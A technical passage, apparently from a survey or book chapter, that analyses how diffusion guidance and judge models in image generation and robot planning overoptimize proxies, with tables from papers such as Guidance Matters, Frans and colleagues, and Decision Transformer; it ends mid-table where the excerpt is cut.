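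Training-free guidance takes an off-the-shelf network, trained on clean pictures, and applies it to the denoised prediction. It is popular because developers can reuse any network that scores pictures. Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Improving Training-free Loss-based Diffusion Guidance*, found a case where it fooled the guiding model. They guided an ImageNet model toward the class "indigo bird" with a standard image classifier, ResNet-50. The guidance succeeded in one run and failed in another, but the classifier's loss became low in both. In the failed run, the classifier was wrong about something it was trained to recognize, whereas in the FLUX.1 reward-hacking examples, the reward did not require the welder who disappeared.

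Shen and colleagues explain this with a proof about smoothness. If a loss never exceeds $C$ in size, then averaging it over normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ gives a function whose slope is at most

$$\frac{C}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}$$

For $C = 1$, the limit is 0.8 at $\sigma = 1$ and 8 at $\sigma = 0.1$. A classifier trained on noisy pictures should behave somewhat like this average, so small changes to its input can't have a large effect while the noise is high. The limit doesn't apply to a network trained on clean pictures.

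This doesn't prove that every training-free guide is more vulnerable. The proof puts an upper limit on how sharply a noise-trained classifier can change but no lower limit on a clean-trained one, so a particular clean-trained network could still be smooth. A network trained on noise also isn't exactly the average of a clean-trained one, and the usual classification loss has no upper bound. The limit also weakens as the noise disappears, so it is of little use for the last sampling steps.

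Pictures made from the classifiers' gradients alone, without a diffusion model, support the conclusion more directly. Shen and colleagues started from random backgrounds and followed each classifier's gradient for 1,000 steps. The noise-trained classifier's gradients produced something that resembled the target class, such as a goldfinch, but ResNet-50's did not.

To fix this, they average the gradient over copies of the predicted picture that have been randomly shifted, resized, recoloured and partly erased. A pattern that exploits one exact arrangement of pixels is unlikely to work on all the copies. With ten copies, the target's colour and shape began to appear in ResNet-50's gradients.

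They also tested the repair on text prompts, using CLIP as the guide. CLIP converts pictures and captions to vectors whose dot product is high when the two match. Guidance might produce pictures that the guide scores too highly, so they scored the results with a larger CLIP model. The repaired method scored 27.7, compared with 25.9 for the best existing method. It also used a different rule for choosing step sizes, so the averaging may not account for the whole gain. The scoring model was only partly independent of the guide, since related models trained in similar ways may share weaknesses.

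### Human raters and CLIP guidance

*GLIDE* (Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2021) compared CLIP guidance with classifier-free guidance in one of the first large text-to-image diffusion models. OpenAI trained a CLIP model on noisy pictures to act as the guide, but human raters preferred classifier-free guidance, both for realism and for how well the pictures matched their captions.

CLIP guidance follows the gradient of a raw dot product, which serves as a logit. The argument about shifted logits therefore partly holds here, although it failed for classifier guidance. If a picture's dot products with all captions rise by the same amount, CLIP still ranks the captions in the same order, but guidance will push toward such pictures. CLIP's training also compares different pictures for each caption, which limits these shifts but doesn't rule them out.

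Nichol and colleagues suggest that the public CLIP models lower sample quality because they weren't trained on noise, so noisy intermediate pictures lie outside their training distribution. This agrees with the later experiments on sports balls. Yet raters preferred classifier-free guidance even to guidance by the noise-trained CLIP, so unfamiliar noise can't be the whole explanation. Guidance may have favored pictures that CLIP wrongly scored highly, or CLIP may have learned less than the generator. Nichol and colleagues say that one advantage of classifier-free guidance is that the generator can use its own knowledge instead of relying on a separate and sometimes smaller model. We can't tell from the raters' preference alone which explanation is right.

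### When the judge's score keeps rising

Classifier-free guidance avoids a separate guiding model, but developers still need some way to judge the results. Many use preference models trained on human choices between pictures. *Guidance Matters* (2026) reports that several of these models reward large guidance scales. For the prompt "An astronaut riding a horse", Stable Diffusion XL's pictures got the following scores from one such judge, HPS v2:

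| $w$ | HPS v2 |
|---|---|
| 5.5 | 31.45 |
| 10 | 32.23 |
| 15 | 32.57 |
| 20 | 32.60 |

The score rises at every step, although the paper describes the picture quality as starting to degrade from overly strong guidance.

The same trend appeared in averages over 100 prompts. HPS v2, ImageReward and CLIP score rose as the scale went from 5.5 to 20. There were two exceptions: PickScore, another preference model, and AES, which rates the attractiveness of a picture without using the prompt. The paper is inconsistent about PickScore, which it later lists among the judges that large scales strongly affect. Its averages for ordinary classifier-free guidance at three scales suggest why:

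| $w$ | HPS v2 | ImageReward | CLIP score | PickScore | AES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 | 28.51 | 0.845 | 31.01 | 22.50 | 6.112 |
| 8.9 | 29.05 | 0.990 | 31.39 | 22.64 | 6.103 |
| 15.1 | 29.30 | 1.032 | 32.23 | 22.61 | 5.992 |

PickScore rises a little and then levels off, while AES falls.

The trend was weaker on a newer model, Stable Diffusion 3.5. Raising the scale from 5.3 to 9.6 left the average HPS v2 score almost unchanged (28.54 and 28.53) and lowered ImageReward from 1.05 to 0.99. So how a judge's scores change with the guidance scale also depends on the generator.

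### Measuring the scale that a method really applies

If judges reward large scales, a new guidance method can appear to improve on the old one merely by guiding harder. *Guidance Matters* tests for this by calculating each method's effective guidance scale. Let $d$ be the difference between the noise predictions with and without the prompt, and let $\hat\epsilon^*$ be the prediction that the new method uses. The effective scale at step $t$ is

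$$w_t = \frac{\langle \hat\epsilon^* - \hat\epsilon(x),\, d\rangle}{\|d\|^2}$$

The effective scale is the length of the method's total push along $d$, in units of $d$. Ordinary guidance at scale $w$ gives exactly $w$. If $d$ is the vector $(1, 0)$ and a method's push is $(6, 2)$, its effective scale is 6, and ordinary guidance can't reproduce the remaining $(0, 2)$ at any scale. For methods that alter the noisy picture instead of the prediction, the paper works backwards from the altered picture to the prediction that would have produced it. It then averages the effective scale over all sampling steps.

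The results show that a method's nominal scale can differ greatly from its effective scale. CFG++, for example, ran at a setting of 0.4 but had an effective scale of about 9.

The paper compares each method first with ordinary guidance at 5.5 and then with ordinary guidance at the method's effective scale. A win rate is the share of prompts for which a judge scores the method's picture higher. These are the results for Stable Diffusion XL on the largest set, with 3,200 prompts:

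| Method | Effective scale | HPS v2 wins against 5.5 | HPS v2 wins against effective scale | Average of five judges, against 5.5 | Average of five judges, against effective scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z-Sampling | 12.4 | 91% | 72% | 70% | 62% |
| CFG++ | 9.1 | 83% | 66% | 61% | 53% |
| SAG | 7.4 | 80% | 64% | 60% | 53% |
| SEG | 6.1 | 70% | 66% | 52% | 49% |
| PAG | 6.0 | 68% | 65% | 53% | 51% |
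| TDG | 8.3 | 67% | 47% | 56% | 48% |
| FreeU | 7.4 | 63% | 50% | 47% | 42% |
| Projected guidance | 13.3 | 18% | 19% | 41% | 41% |

SAG, SEG and PAG disturb the network's attention layers to produce a weaker prediction, then push away from it. FreeU amplifies some of the network's internal features. Z-Sampling alternates guided denoising with steps that add noise back under weaker guidance.

The paper's abstract overstates the result when it says that all the methods suffer severely from the fairer comparison. PAG and SEG lost only 3 or 4 points with HPS v2. But their effective scales were barely above 5.5, so the paper's explanation predicts a small loss. Among the methods with scales above 7, all but projected guidance lost between 13 and 20 points.

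The results at the top and bottom of the table are less certain. Z-Sampling seems to offer a real improvement, but on the 100-prompt set it was compared with ordinary guidance at 13.5, which scored strangely low. Ordinary guidance averaged 28.80 on HPS v2 there, below the 29.05 it averaged at 8.9 in another comparison. The two comparisons may have used different samplers. Projected guidance beat ordinary guidance at 5.5 on only 20 percent of the 100 prompts, but its average score was higher (28.70 against 28.51). Both can be true only if its wins were, on average, more than four times as large as its losses.

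Another weakness of the method is that it averages the effective scale over the sampling steps. Guidance has different effects at different noise levels, and the paper shows that the effective scale varies over the steps differently for each guidance method. Two methods with an average of 8 may therefore produce different pictures, even if both push only in the direction $d$. The effective scale is still a better unit for comparing guidance methods than the nominal scale.

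### A method designed to score well

The paper introduces TDG (transcendent diffusion guidance) to show how easily a method can gain from the judges' bias. TDG replaces a random half of the words in the prompt with blanks, makes a third prediction from this damaged prompt, and adds a push away from that prediction. The paper tries many combinations of the method's two adjustable numbers and keeps the one with the highest HPS v2 win rate.

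Most of TDG's gain probably comes from a factor of 1.8 in its formula. With the chosen settings, the push away from the prediction without a prompt has a scale of 7.15 by itself, instead of 5.5, and part of TDG's additional push points in the same direction. According to HPS v2, TDG beat ordinary guidance at 5.5 on 67 percent of prompts, but on only 47 percent when ordinary guidance used TDG's effective scale. A developer who published only the 67 percent figure could have presented TDG as an improvement.

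TDG may do slightly more than raise the guidance scale. On GenEval, a benchmark that checks whether pictures contain the right objects, numbers and colours, it scored 58.3 percent overall, compared with 57.2 percent for ordinary guidance at the same effective scale and 55.8 percent at a scale of 5.5. But with 553 prompts, the one-point difference at the same effective scale could easily be chance.

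The problem persisted with newer judges. With HPS v3, TDG's win rate on 100 prompts fell from 59 to 49 percent when the guidance scales matched, and SAG's fell from 66 to 56 percent.

### Do people simply like vivid colour?

If people like vivid pictures, a preference model that scores them highly may be right rather than fooled. *Guidance Matters* itself says that people often prefer brilliant colours, citing a psychology study by Lin, Mottaghi and Shams on saturation and the enjoyment of real-life images.

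Even so, the judge models would be wrong if people like saturation only up to a point and the models keep rewarding it past that point. This would be an extremal failure in Manheim and Garrabrant's sense.

The paper does show that saturation itself raises the scores. It changed only the saturation of 20 real photographs, and the scores rose significantly with saturation for 14 of them with HPS v2 and for 14 with ImageReward. This is better evidence than the results for guided pictures, because the content of each photograph stays the same. However, people did not rate the altered photographs, so the test can't show at what saturation human preference peaks or whether the scores keep rising beyond that point.

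Human raters also didn't compare the pictures generated at different scales. The paper's evidence that quality falls is mainly example pictures, which are persuasive at the highest scales but don't show how many people would agree. FID on a set of 30,000 captions was worse at scales of 9.0 (16.1) and 10.8 (14.2) than at 5.5 (13.6), but FID also penalizes lost variety.

Some of the rise in the judges' scores may well be deserved, because stronger guidance also makes pictures match their prompts better. On OneIG-Bench, another benchmark, raising the scale from 5.5 to 10 increased the prompt-matching score from 0.564 to 0.594 and lowered the diversity score from 0.440 to 0.404. A scale of 10 could be the better choice for a user who wants one picture that follows a complicated prompt.

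The paper therefore shows that several judges give higher scores to images made at higher guidance scales, and that this distorts comparisons between methods. It doesn't show at what scale people start to like the pictures less. Based on the examples, that scale is probably below 20 for Stable Diffusion XL, but finding it would require asking people. Nichol and colleagues used human comparisons to look for the best scale for each kind of guidance in GLIDE.

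### What an independent measure requires

A judge that agrees with people on ordinary pictures can still be unreliable at high guidance scales. In the earlier example, guidance increases a picture's vividness $x$, and the user's true objective is $u = x - x^2/8$. Suppose the judge scores pictures by $v = x - x^2/16$, which penalizes excessive vividness half as much. On the base model's samples, the judge's scores correlate at 0.996 with the true objective. But the judge's average score peaks at $w = 8$, while the true objective peaks at $w = 4$ and has fallen back to its unguided value by $w = 8$.

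The covariance identity explains the error. Write the judge's score as $v = u + e$, where $e$ is its error, and let $r$ be the proxy that guidance increases. Under exact tilting,

$$\frac{d}{dw}\,\mathbb{E}_w[v] = \mathrm{Cov}_w(u, r) + \mathrm{Cov}_w(e, r)$$

The judge shows the right direction of change only if the second term doesn't outweigh the first. Even a small error in the judge can mislead if guidance consistently increases it, while a large error can be harmless if it is unrelated to the proxy. The covariances are calculated over the guided samples, so a developer has to check the judge on strongly guided pictures.

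A different network helps as a judge only to the extent that its errors differ from the guide's. A larger version of the same model may share the guide's errors, and two preference models trained on similar human choices may both score saturated colour too highly. Using several judges trained in different ways is safer. For example, AES fell at high scales while HPS v2 rose, though AES doesn't measure whether a picture fits its prompt.

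A judge also stops being independent once developers use it to choose settings. The search over TDG's settings selected for high HPS v2 scores, even though its sampler never used HPS v2's gradient. Developers can choose settings with one judge and report results from another, or keep a set of human ratings out of the tuning.

Human ratings are the most direct measure of what users want, but they depend on which pictures the raters see. If a new method is compared with ordinary guidance at only one scale, its effect can't be separated from the effect of stronger guidance. Raters therefore need to see ordinary guidance at several scales, including some well above the usual setting. To judge variety, they also need to see several samples from the same prompt together, because they can't tell that all the malamutes look alike if they see only one picture at a time for each prompt.

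## What happens when a planner is guided more strongly?

Stronger guidance usually makes a planner succeed more often up to some scale and less often beyond it. In the clearest experiment, a simulated robot reached its goal in 46 percent of attempts with ordinary conditional sampling, 69 percent at a scale of 3, and 27 percent at a scale of 10. A simulator tested whether the robot's actions worked, so these figures don't depend on a judge model.

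### From noise to a plan

A diffusion planner generates a whole sequence of future states and actions at once, much as an image model generates all the pixels of a picture. The plan is a grid of numbers with one column per time step. In a simple maze task, each column has four numbers for the state and two for the action, so a plan of 256 steps has 1,536 numbers. Training adds noise to recorded trajectories, and the network learns to remove it.

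*Local Manifold Approximation and Projection for Manifold-Aware Diffusion Planning* (Lee and Choi, 2025) describes Diffuser, an influential planner of this kind that Janner and colleagues introduced in 2022. A second network learns to predict a trajectory's return from a noisy version of it. At each denoising step, Diffuser shifts the average outcome by $w$ times the step's noise variance times the gradient of the predicted return. It then adds fresh noise and overwrites the first state in the plan with the robot's actual state. Once the plan is free of noise, the robot carries out the first action, observes the result and plans again. This is classifier guidance, with the return predictor as the guiding model.

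Decision Diffuser, which Ajay and colleagues introduced the same year, uses classifier-free guidance instead. Its network receives the desired return or another condition, such as a constraint, so the user sets both a return target and a guidance scale. For goal-reaching tasks, a planner can receive the goal as its condition.

Decision Diffuser plans only states, and a separate network infers the action that leads from each state to the next. *What Makes a Good Diffusion Planner for Decision Making?* (Lu, Han and colleagues, 2025) found that in simple mazes this approach did about as well as planning states and actions together, and that it did much better for robots with many joints. When a planner generates both together, the denoising procedure does not force a planned state to follow from the planned action.

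### Measuring the true objective

Image experiments need stand-ins for the true objective, such as FID or a preference model, and these may share errors with the guiding model. A simulator can check directly whether a robot reached its goal, or add up the reward it collected. It can also help locate a failure by showing that a plan crosses a wall or that an action doesn't lead to the planned state.

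The benchmark's reward depends on how well its designers described the task, so a robot that reaches the goal by an undesirable route may still count as a success. Success also depends on how well the robot follows the plan and how often it makes a new one. Diffuser replans after every action, so it can recover from some bad plans.

### Guiding one action at a time

Frans and colleagues guide a policy that chooses one action at a time. Their guided policy weights each of the reference policy's actions by $f^w$, where $f$ is a non-negative, non-decreasing function of the action's advantage. They prove that this policy is at least as good as the reference using the fact that two non-decreasing functions of the same quantity have non-negative covariance. The weight $f^w$ and the action's expected return are both non-decreasing functions of the advantage, so the reweighting can't lower the average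 expected return in any state.

If $f$ is the exponential function, the guided policy is the reference policy reweighted toward actions with higher advantage, and $w$ sets the trade-off between advantage and closeness to the reference. Several older methods fix this trade-off during training, so trying another setting requires retraining. Frans and colleagues instead train once and then vary $w$.

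The theorem compares each guided policy with the reference, but it doesn't compare one scale with another. Return can fall as $w$ rises even if the advantages are correct and the sampling is exact. This is because an action's advantage is calculated as if the reference policy will choose all later actions, when the guided policy will actually choose them.

Suppose a robot must choose between two doors. Behind door A it reaches the goal 60 percent of the time, whatever it does. Behind door B are two corridors, one that always leads to the goal and one that never does. The reference policy picks each door and each corridor half the time, so it reaches the goal from door B 50 percent of the time. Guidance at scale $w$ weights each choice by $f^w$, where $f$ is the reference policy's chance of reaching the goal after that choice. The wrong corridor has $f = 0$, so at any positive scale the robot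 always takes the right one, which makes door B the better choice. But guidance weights the doors by $0.6^w$ and $0.5^w$, so the robot chooses door A more often as $w$ increases.

| $w$ | Chance of choosing door A | Chance of reaching the goal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 55% |
| 1 | 55% | 78% |
| 3 | 63% | 75% |
| 8 | 81% | 68% |

The guided policy outperforms the reference policy at every scale, as the theorem implies, but its success peaks at a low scale and then declines as the scale increases. The decline is proxy error, because guidance optimizes the advantage under the reference policy, whereas the true objective is the return of the guided policy.

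Frans and colleagues tested goal-conditioned guidance on 24 simulated tasks. A scale of 0 imitates the recorded behaviour without regard to the goal. A scale of 1 imitates the actions that preceded reaching the goal in the data, and a scale of 3 extrapolates beyond that. These are the success rates for some of the tasks, with the average of all 24:

| Task | $w=0$ | $w=1$ | $w=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
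| Point in a giant maze | 0% | 4% | 30% |
| Point in a maze with random teleporters | 0% | 46% | 41% |
| Four-legged robot in a medium maze | 15% | 42% | 53% |
| Robot arm moving one cube, from images | 1% | 13% | 37% |
| Robot arm moving two cubes, from images | 0% | 10% | 7% |
| Average of 24 tasks | 2.6% | 16.6% | 22.2% |

A scale of 3 did better than a scale of 1 on 17 tasks, worse on 3 and equally well on 4, though many of the differences are small compared with the variation between training runs. When Frans and colleagues tried more scales, success generally rose with $w$ but sometimes declined past a certain point. They think it declined probably because the policy had moved too far from the data. In separate experiments with a learned value function, stronger guidance also helped only until performance diverged, and for the final comparison they chose the best scale for each task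 from values between 1 and 3.

The turning point depends on the network as well as the task. Frans and colleagues compared a single network that makes both predictions with two separate networks. The single network generally performed and extrapolated better, which they credit to its shared representations. Another plausible reason is that guidance multiplies the difference between the two predictions. Errors that both predictions share cancel out, but the unrelated errors of two separate networks don't, and a high scale magnifies them.

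### When the scale should make no difference

The experiments with the learned value function used the 0-or-1 version of $f$, so Frans and colleagues' theory doesn't explain why varying $w$ improved performance.

The two-interval example of Chidambaram and colleagues suggests an explanation. In it, a deterministic sampler pushed its outputs toward the edge furthest from the other class, although the exact tilt didn't depend on the scale. Frans and colleagues also use a deterministic sampler, so raising $w$ may push the sampled actions further from the below-average ones even after the sampled actions have reached the above-average region.

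Suppose the action is a steering angle, the data contain angles from −30 to 30 degrees, and every positive angle is better than average. The ideal policy would reproduce the recorded mix of positive angles, but a strongly guided sampler would concentrate near 30 degrees. That helps if 30 degrees is the best angle, but hurts if 10 degrees is best and 30 is barely above average. The 0-or-1 label records only whether an action is better than average, not by how much, and the sampler in effect treats distance from bad actions as a sign of quality.

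A second explanation is that the network blurs the boundary between good and bad actions. If it gives a borderline action a 0.7 chance of being good instead of 0 or 1, that action's weight is $0.7^w$, which does depend on the scale. Both effects could occur at once, and the experiments don't separate them.

### A sweep over subgoals

Frans and colleagues found that guiding the choice of single actions barely helped a four-legged robot in the largest maze. Its success rate was 0 percent at $w = 1$ and 1 percent at $w = 3$. When they used one policy to propose subgoals and another to reach them, guiding both raised the success rate from 14 to 38 percent.

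*Diffusion Subgoal Planning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) applies guidance only to subgoals. Its planner generates a subgoal, a state for the robot to reach within a short time, such as 25 steps, and uses classifier-free guidance to steer it toward the final goal. An unguided low-level policy chooses the actions.

Zhang and colleagues show that, under exact sampling, guidance multiplies a subgoal's probability by $Q^w$, where $Q$ measures how likely the recorded behaviour is to reach the final goal after passing through the subgoal. If one subgoal leads to the goal twice as often as another, guidance multiplies its relative weight by 2 at $w = 1$, by 8 at $w = 3$ and by about 1,000 at $w = 10$. The planner does not use a value function, which they see as an advantage because value estimates for distant goals are noisy.

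They then varied the guidance scale while keeping the trained networks fixed. AntMaze-Giant is the largest maze with the four-legged robot, and in Scene-Play a robot arm handles objects such as a cube, a drawer and a window.

| Task | $w$ | Task success | Valid and reached | Valid subgoals | Distance from data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze-Giant | 1 | 46.0% | 68.8% | 100.0% | 1.6 |
| AntMaze-Giant | 3 | 69.2% | 62.1% | 100.0% | 1.7 |
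| AntMaze-Giant | 5 | 56.4% | 51.6% | 98.8% | 1.8 |
| AntMaze-Giant | 10 | 27.0% | 40.6% | 96.9% | 2.1 |
| Scene-Play | 1 | 35.6% | 92.4% | 98.0% | 1.8 |
| Scene-Play | 3 | 50.4% | 90.7% | 96.5% | 2.0 |
| Scene-Play | 5 | 62.6% | 86.6% | 94.5% | 2.4 |
| Scene-Play | 10 | 35.2% | 45.3% | 84.4% | 3.7 |

The distance is the average gap between a subgoal and the nearest recorded state, with each coordinate divided by its standard deviation in the data. A subgoal counts as reached if the low-level policy gets close enough to it within the allotted steps.

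Reachability starts to fall before success peaks. From $w = 1$ to $w = 3$ in the maze, the robot reached fewer of its subgoals but reached the final goal more often, probably because the subgoals it did reach were more useful. For example, suppose reaching a subgoal brings the robot 10 metres closer to the goal at $w = 1$, 13 metres at $w = 3$ and 15 metres at $w = 10$. Multiplying these invented distances by the measured reach rates gives average progress of 6.9, 8.1 and 6.1 metres. A developer who tuned guidance by reachability alone would have set it too low, while tuning by how ambitious the subgoals were would have set it too high.

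Success peaks at different scales in the two tasks, and the reachability of subgoals may explain why. By $w = 5$, the share of subgoals reached had dropped by 17 points in the maze but by only 6 in Scene-Play, where success was still rising. Zhang and colleagues offer another explanation, that manipulation requires more precise subgoals and so benefits from stronger guidance. In a wider sweep, success on the four tasks rose and then fell as the scale increased, with the best scale around 3 for moving through mazes and 5 for manipulation. Zhang and colleagues chose 1.5 for a humanoid robot.

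Most of the failed subgoals at $w = 10$ were possible states that the robot didn't reach in time. In the maze, 56 percent of subgoals were valid but missed, and 3 percent were invalid. These misses could happen even with exact sampling from the tilted distribution, since tilting favours states that the recorded robot reached only on its fastest runs. Exact sampling could never produce an invalid subgoal, however, because every recorded state is valid. The rise in invalid subgoals in Scene-Play, from 2 to 16 percent, must therefore come from the sampler or the network.

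The sweep tracks task success but not the proxy, so it doesn't fully establish overoptimization. If the average $Q$ of the chosen subgoals also fell at $w = 10$, the sampler would be the cause of the drop in success. The results do show that success still drops when the value function is removed from subgoal selection.

### The guidance gap

Classifier guidance with exact scores samples the right distribution at $w = 1$, but planners that use a return predictor, such as Diffuser, do not. As Lee and Choi explain, a return predictor that minimizes squared error learns $\mathbb{E}[J(\tau_0) \mid \tau_i]$, the average return $J$ of the finished plans $\tau_0$ that the noisy plan $\tau_i$ could become. Exact tilting needs $\log \mathbb{E}[e^{J(\tau_0)} \mid \tau_i]$ instead. By Jensen's inequality, the plain average is smaller than this whenever the return is uncertain and equal to it otherwise.

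For example, suppose one noisy plan is equally likely to become a plan with a return of 0 or 4, and another is certain to have a return of 2. The return predictor gives both a value of 2. Exact tilting gives the first plan 3.8 times the weight of the second at $w = 1$, and 27 times at $w = 2$. The predictor therefore undervalues noisy plans that might still turn out very well.

Lee and Choi call the distance between the correct gradient and the predictor's gradient the guidance gap. They claim that for some noisy plan it is at least

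$$\frac{c\,\sqrt{d}}{\sqrt{1-\alpha_i}}$$

where $d$ is the number of numbers in the plan, $1-\alpha_i$ is the noise variance at step $i$, and $c$ is a positive constant that doesn't depend on $d$. On this account, making a plan four times as long would double the bound, so guidance would become less reliable in long tasks.

The proof doesn't establish this. It relies on a noise vector with $d$ coordinates having a length of about $\sqrt{d}$, but the gap depends on how strongly the noise correlates with the return, and a long random vector still has only a small component in any one direction. A simple case contradicts the bound. If the numbers in a plan are independent and normally distributed, and the return is a bounded function of the first one alone, the other numbers don't affect either gradient, so the gap is the same whether the plan has 10 numbers or 10,000.

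The gap can still grow with the length of a plan when the return sums rewards over many steps. But even a large gap shows only that the guidance is wrong. Experiments are needed to tell whether the guidance pushes plans off-manifold in practice.

### Projecting plans back toward the data

Lee and Choi's repair, local manifold approximation and projection (LoMAP), corrects the plan after each guided denoising step:

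1. Estimate the finished plan from the current noisy one.
2. Find the 5, 10 or 20 recorded trajectories most similar to that estimate.
3. Add noise to those trajectories until they match the current noise level.
4. Find the main directions in which they vary, keeping enough to account for 99 percent of the variance.
5. Remove any part of the current plan that lies outside those directions.

The repair needs no further training, but it doesn't guarantee a valid trajectory, because the directions in step 4 allow any mixture of the neighbouring trajectories. If some of them pass a pillar on the left and others on the right, their average goes through the pillar, and the projection won't correct this error.

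One test of the method generated several plans between each pair of random points in a large maze and counted a pair as a failure if any plan crossed a wall. With 10 plans per pair, Diffuser failed for 50 percent of pairs and the projected version for 35 percent. With 30 plans, those figures rose to 66 and 38 percent, and a method that used explicit information about the walls failed for 61 percent.

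This comparison isn't good evidence about the guidance gap, because the planner received only a start and a goal. Lee and Choi list the return-guidance scales they tried for other tasks but none for these mazes. Diffuser's wall-crossing plans may therefore come from the base model and from fixing the two endpoints, without any return gradient.

Lee and Choi did use return guidance in their locomotion experiments, in which simulated robots walk, run or hop. They compared each planned state with the state the simulator produced from the preceding state and action. The projection reduced the squared error on all nine datasets, by 8 to 39 percent, and the average task score rose from 77.5 to 82.8. On tasks with a four-legged robot in a maze, the average score rose from 13.3 to 34.2 for Diffuser, and from 55.3 to 86.7 for a planner that first chose subgoals.

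The projection makes plans more feasible, but these results don't show whether it allows stronger guidance. Lee and Choi chose a scale for each task, from 0.0001 to 0.3 for locomotion and from 0.001 to 5 for the maze. They would need to raise the scale step by step, with and without the projection, to find out whether it moves the turning point. They also acknowledge that staying close to recorded trajectories may prevent the planner from finding new behaviour.

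### Ranking plans instead of guiding them

A planner can also pursue a high return without guidance by sampling many plans from the base model and keeping the one that a critic, a network that estimates the return, scores highest. This is best-of-$n$ applied to plans. Lu and colleagues trained and evaluated more than 6,000 diffusion models and found that best-of-$n$ worked best overall, although most earlier planners had relied on guidance. The exception was a set of kitchen tasks with a robot arm, where it did slightly worse than classifier-free guidance.

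They attribute the exception to the quality of the data. The maze datasets contain many near-optimal trajectories, while most of the kitchen data are well below the best. Ranking can only choose among the plans the base model produces. A sample of 50 plans will almost certainly include an excellent one if one plan in five is excellent, but the chance is only about 5 percent if one in a thousand is. Guidance may do better in the second case because it changes which plans the model produces.

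To check their conclusions, Lu and colleagues repeated the comparison on eight tasks with a simulated robotic hand. Four of the datasets came from an expert policy. The other four mixed human demonstrations with the output of a policy that imitated them. These are the average scores:

| Method | Expert data | Mixed data | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | 115.4 | 23.6 | 69.5 |
| Classifier-free guidance | 111.7 | 23.8 | 67.7 |
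| Classifier guidance | 107.4 | 16.6 | 62.0 |
| One unguided plan | 105.5 | 16.3 | 60.9 |

Ranking scores higher on the expert data but not on the mixed data, as their explanation predicts. However, its lead over classifier-free guidance comes entirely from one task, in which the hand hammers a nail. On the other three expert datasets, classifier-free guidance averages 113.3 and ranking averages 111.9. The evidence against classifier guidance is stronger, since classifier guidance barely improved on a single unguided plan.

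For guidance, Lu and colleagues tuned both the guidance scale and the return target for each task, because a fixed target could produce unrealistic plans. Ranking needed no such tuning, but it used 50 candidate plans for each decision, which takes much more computation than generating one.

Ranking finished plans from the base model should be less prone to some failures of guidance. The critic's gradient never alters a plan, so it can't push the sampler toward adversarial patterns. The plans the critic scores are also more like its training data than noisy or strongly guided plans are.

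Ranking plans by the critic's score still favors plans that the critic overrates. If the critic's errors and the true returns are independent and normally distributed, this only makes the critic overestimate the chosen plan's return, and that plan is still better on average than a typical one.

Rare but large errors can do more damage. If one plan in 100 is infeasible and the critic rates every infeasible plan above every feasible one, a single random plan fails 1 percent of the time, the best-rated of 50 fails 39 percent of the time, and the best-rated of 500 fails 99 percent of the time. In Lee and Choi's maze test, larger samples were more likely to include a plan that crossed a wall, and a critic may rate such a plan highly because it offers a shortcut. This apparently wasn't a serious problem for Lu and colleagues, whose planner ranked 50 candidates and scored 203.6 on a large maze where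 Diffuser had scored 123. Larger samples are still risky, because ranking more candidates selects harder for the critic's score, just as raising $w$ makes guidance push harder toward it.

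## What happens when a policy is asked for more reward than its data contain?

A policy asked for more reward than its data contain usually earns about as much as the better trajectories in the data, or far less. Which of these happens depends on the data and on how the network uses the request. When rewards depend partly on luck, even a request within the recorded range can make a policy worse, and perfect learning would not prevent this.

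### Requesting a return

In *Decision Transformer*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) trained a transformer, the kind of network behind large language models, to choose actions. They labelled every step of each recorded trajectory with its return-to-go, the total reward from that step to the end. A trajectory with rewards of 2, 0 and 3 gets the labels 5, 3 and 3. The network learns to predict the recorded action from the recent labels, states and actions. To use it, the operator enters a target total reward, such as 5, as the first label. If the first action earns 2, the program subtracts 2 from the target, and the next label is 3.

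Suppose the network learned this perfectly. Let $\pi_0(a \mid s)$ be the probability that the recorded behaviour chose action $a$ in state $s$, and let $G$ be the return that followed. With a target of $g$, the policy is

$$\pi_g(a \mid s) = \pi_0(a \mid s)\,\frac{P(G = g \mid s, a)}{P(G = g \mid s)}$$

The target selects the trajectories in the data that earned exactly $g$, and the policy copies their actions. A target of 50 therefore makes the policy less likely to choose an action that usually leads to 100.

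A guidance scale multiplies a preference rather than requesting a specific return. When the proxy is bounded, the tilted distribution exists at every scale, and as the scale rises it approaches the best-scoring outputs the base model can produce. A return target, however, can be set above the highest recorded return. The formula for the policy then divides zero by zero, so the network has no correct policy to approximate, but it still outputs an action.

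Chen and colleagues tested how closely conditioning resembles imitating a subset of the data. On eight datasets of simulated robots, imitating only the best 10 percent of the data scored 56.7 on average, and Decision Transformer scored 54.9 (their table gives 56.1, but its rows average 54.9). On the Atari game Breakout, where data were scarcer, imitating the best 10 percent scored 28.5 and Decision Transformer scored 267.5. Decision Transformer had evidently learned something useful from trajectories outside the best 10 percent.

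### Requested and achieved returns

Chen and colleagues also varied the target return over a wide range. The achieved return was highly correlated with the target on every task, and matched it almost perfectly on Pong and on two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Walker. On the game Seaquest, the policy exceeded the highest recorded return when the target was set above it.

The Seaquest result shows that extrapolation is possible, but the data were poor. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a professional player scores 100, Decision Transformer's reported score was 2.5, and plain imitation of the same data scored 2.1.

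Chen and colleagues conjectured that their method needs no special caution because it never optimizes a learned value function and so cannot exploit errors in one. This removes one source of error, but the network can still make extrapolation errors when asked for more reward than its data contain.

### Where the curve drops

*Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen, Zheng and Grover, 2022) compared Decision Transformer with RvS, a simpler return-conditioned policy. RvS uses a small feedforward network that receives only the current state and the average reward requested per remaining step. The return RvS achieved typically followed the target up to about the highest return in the data, then fell as the target increased further.

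The drop in performance depended on the data. On Walker, RvS maintained its performance with data from a medium policy, about a third as good as an expert, and with a mixture of medium and expert data. Its performance fell quickly with replay data, which contain everything recorded while the medium policy was learning, mostly with low returns. Decision Transformer maintained its performance on all three datasets.

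Nguyen and colleagues suspected that a transformer can give an unfamiliar return label little weight because the label is a separate item in the sequence. To test this, they joined each label to its state so that the network had to process them together. The modified Decision Transformer followed the target return closely, but its performance degraded quickly when the target exceeded the returns in the data. This is good evidence for their explanation, since little else about the network had changed.

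The table gives scores when the target was an expert's return, with 100 meaning expert performance. The repaired version of RvS uses both changes described below.

| Robot and data | RvS | RvS, repaired | Decision Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
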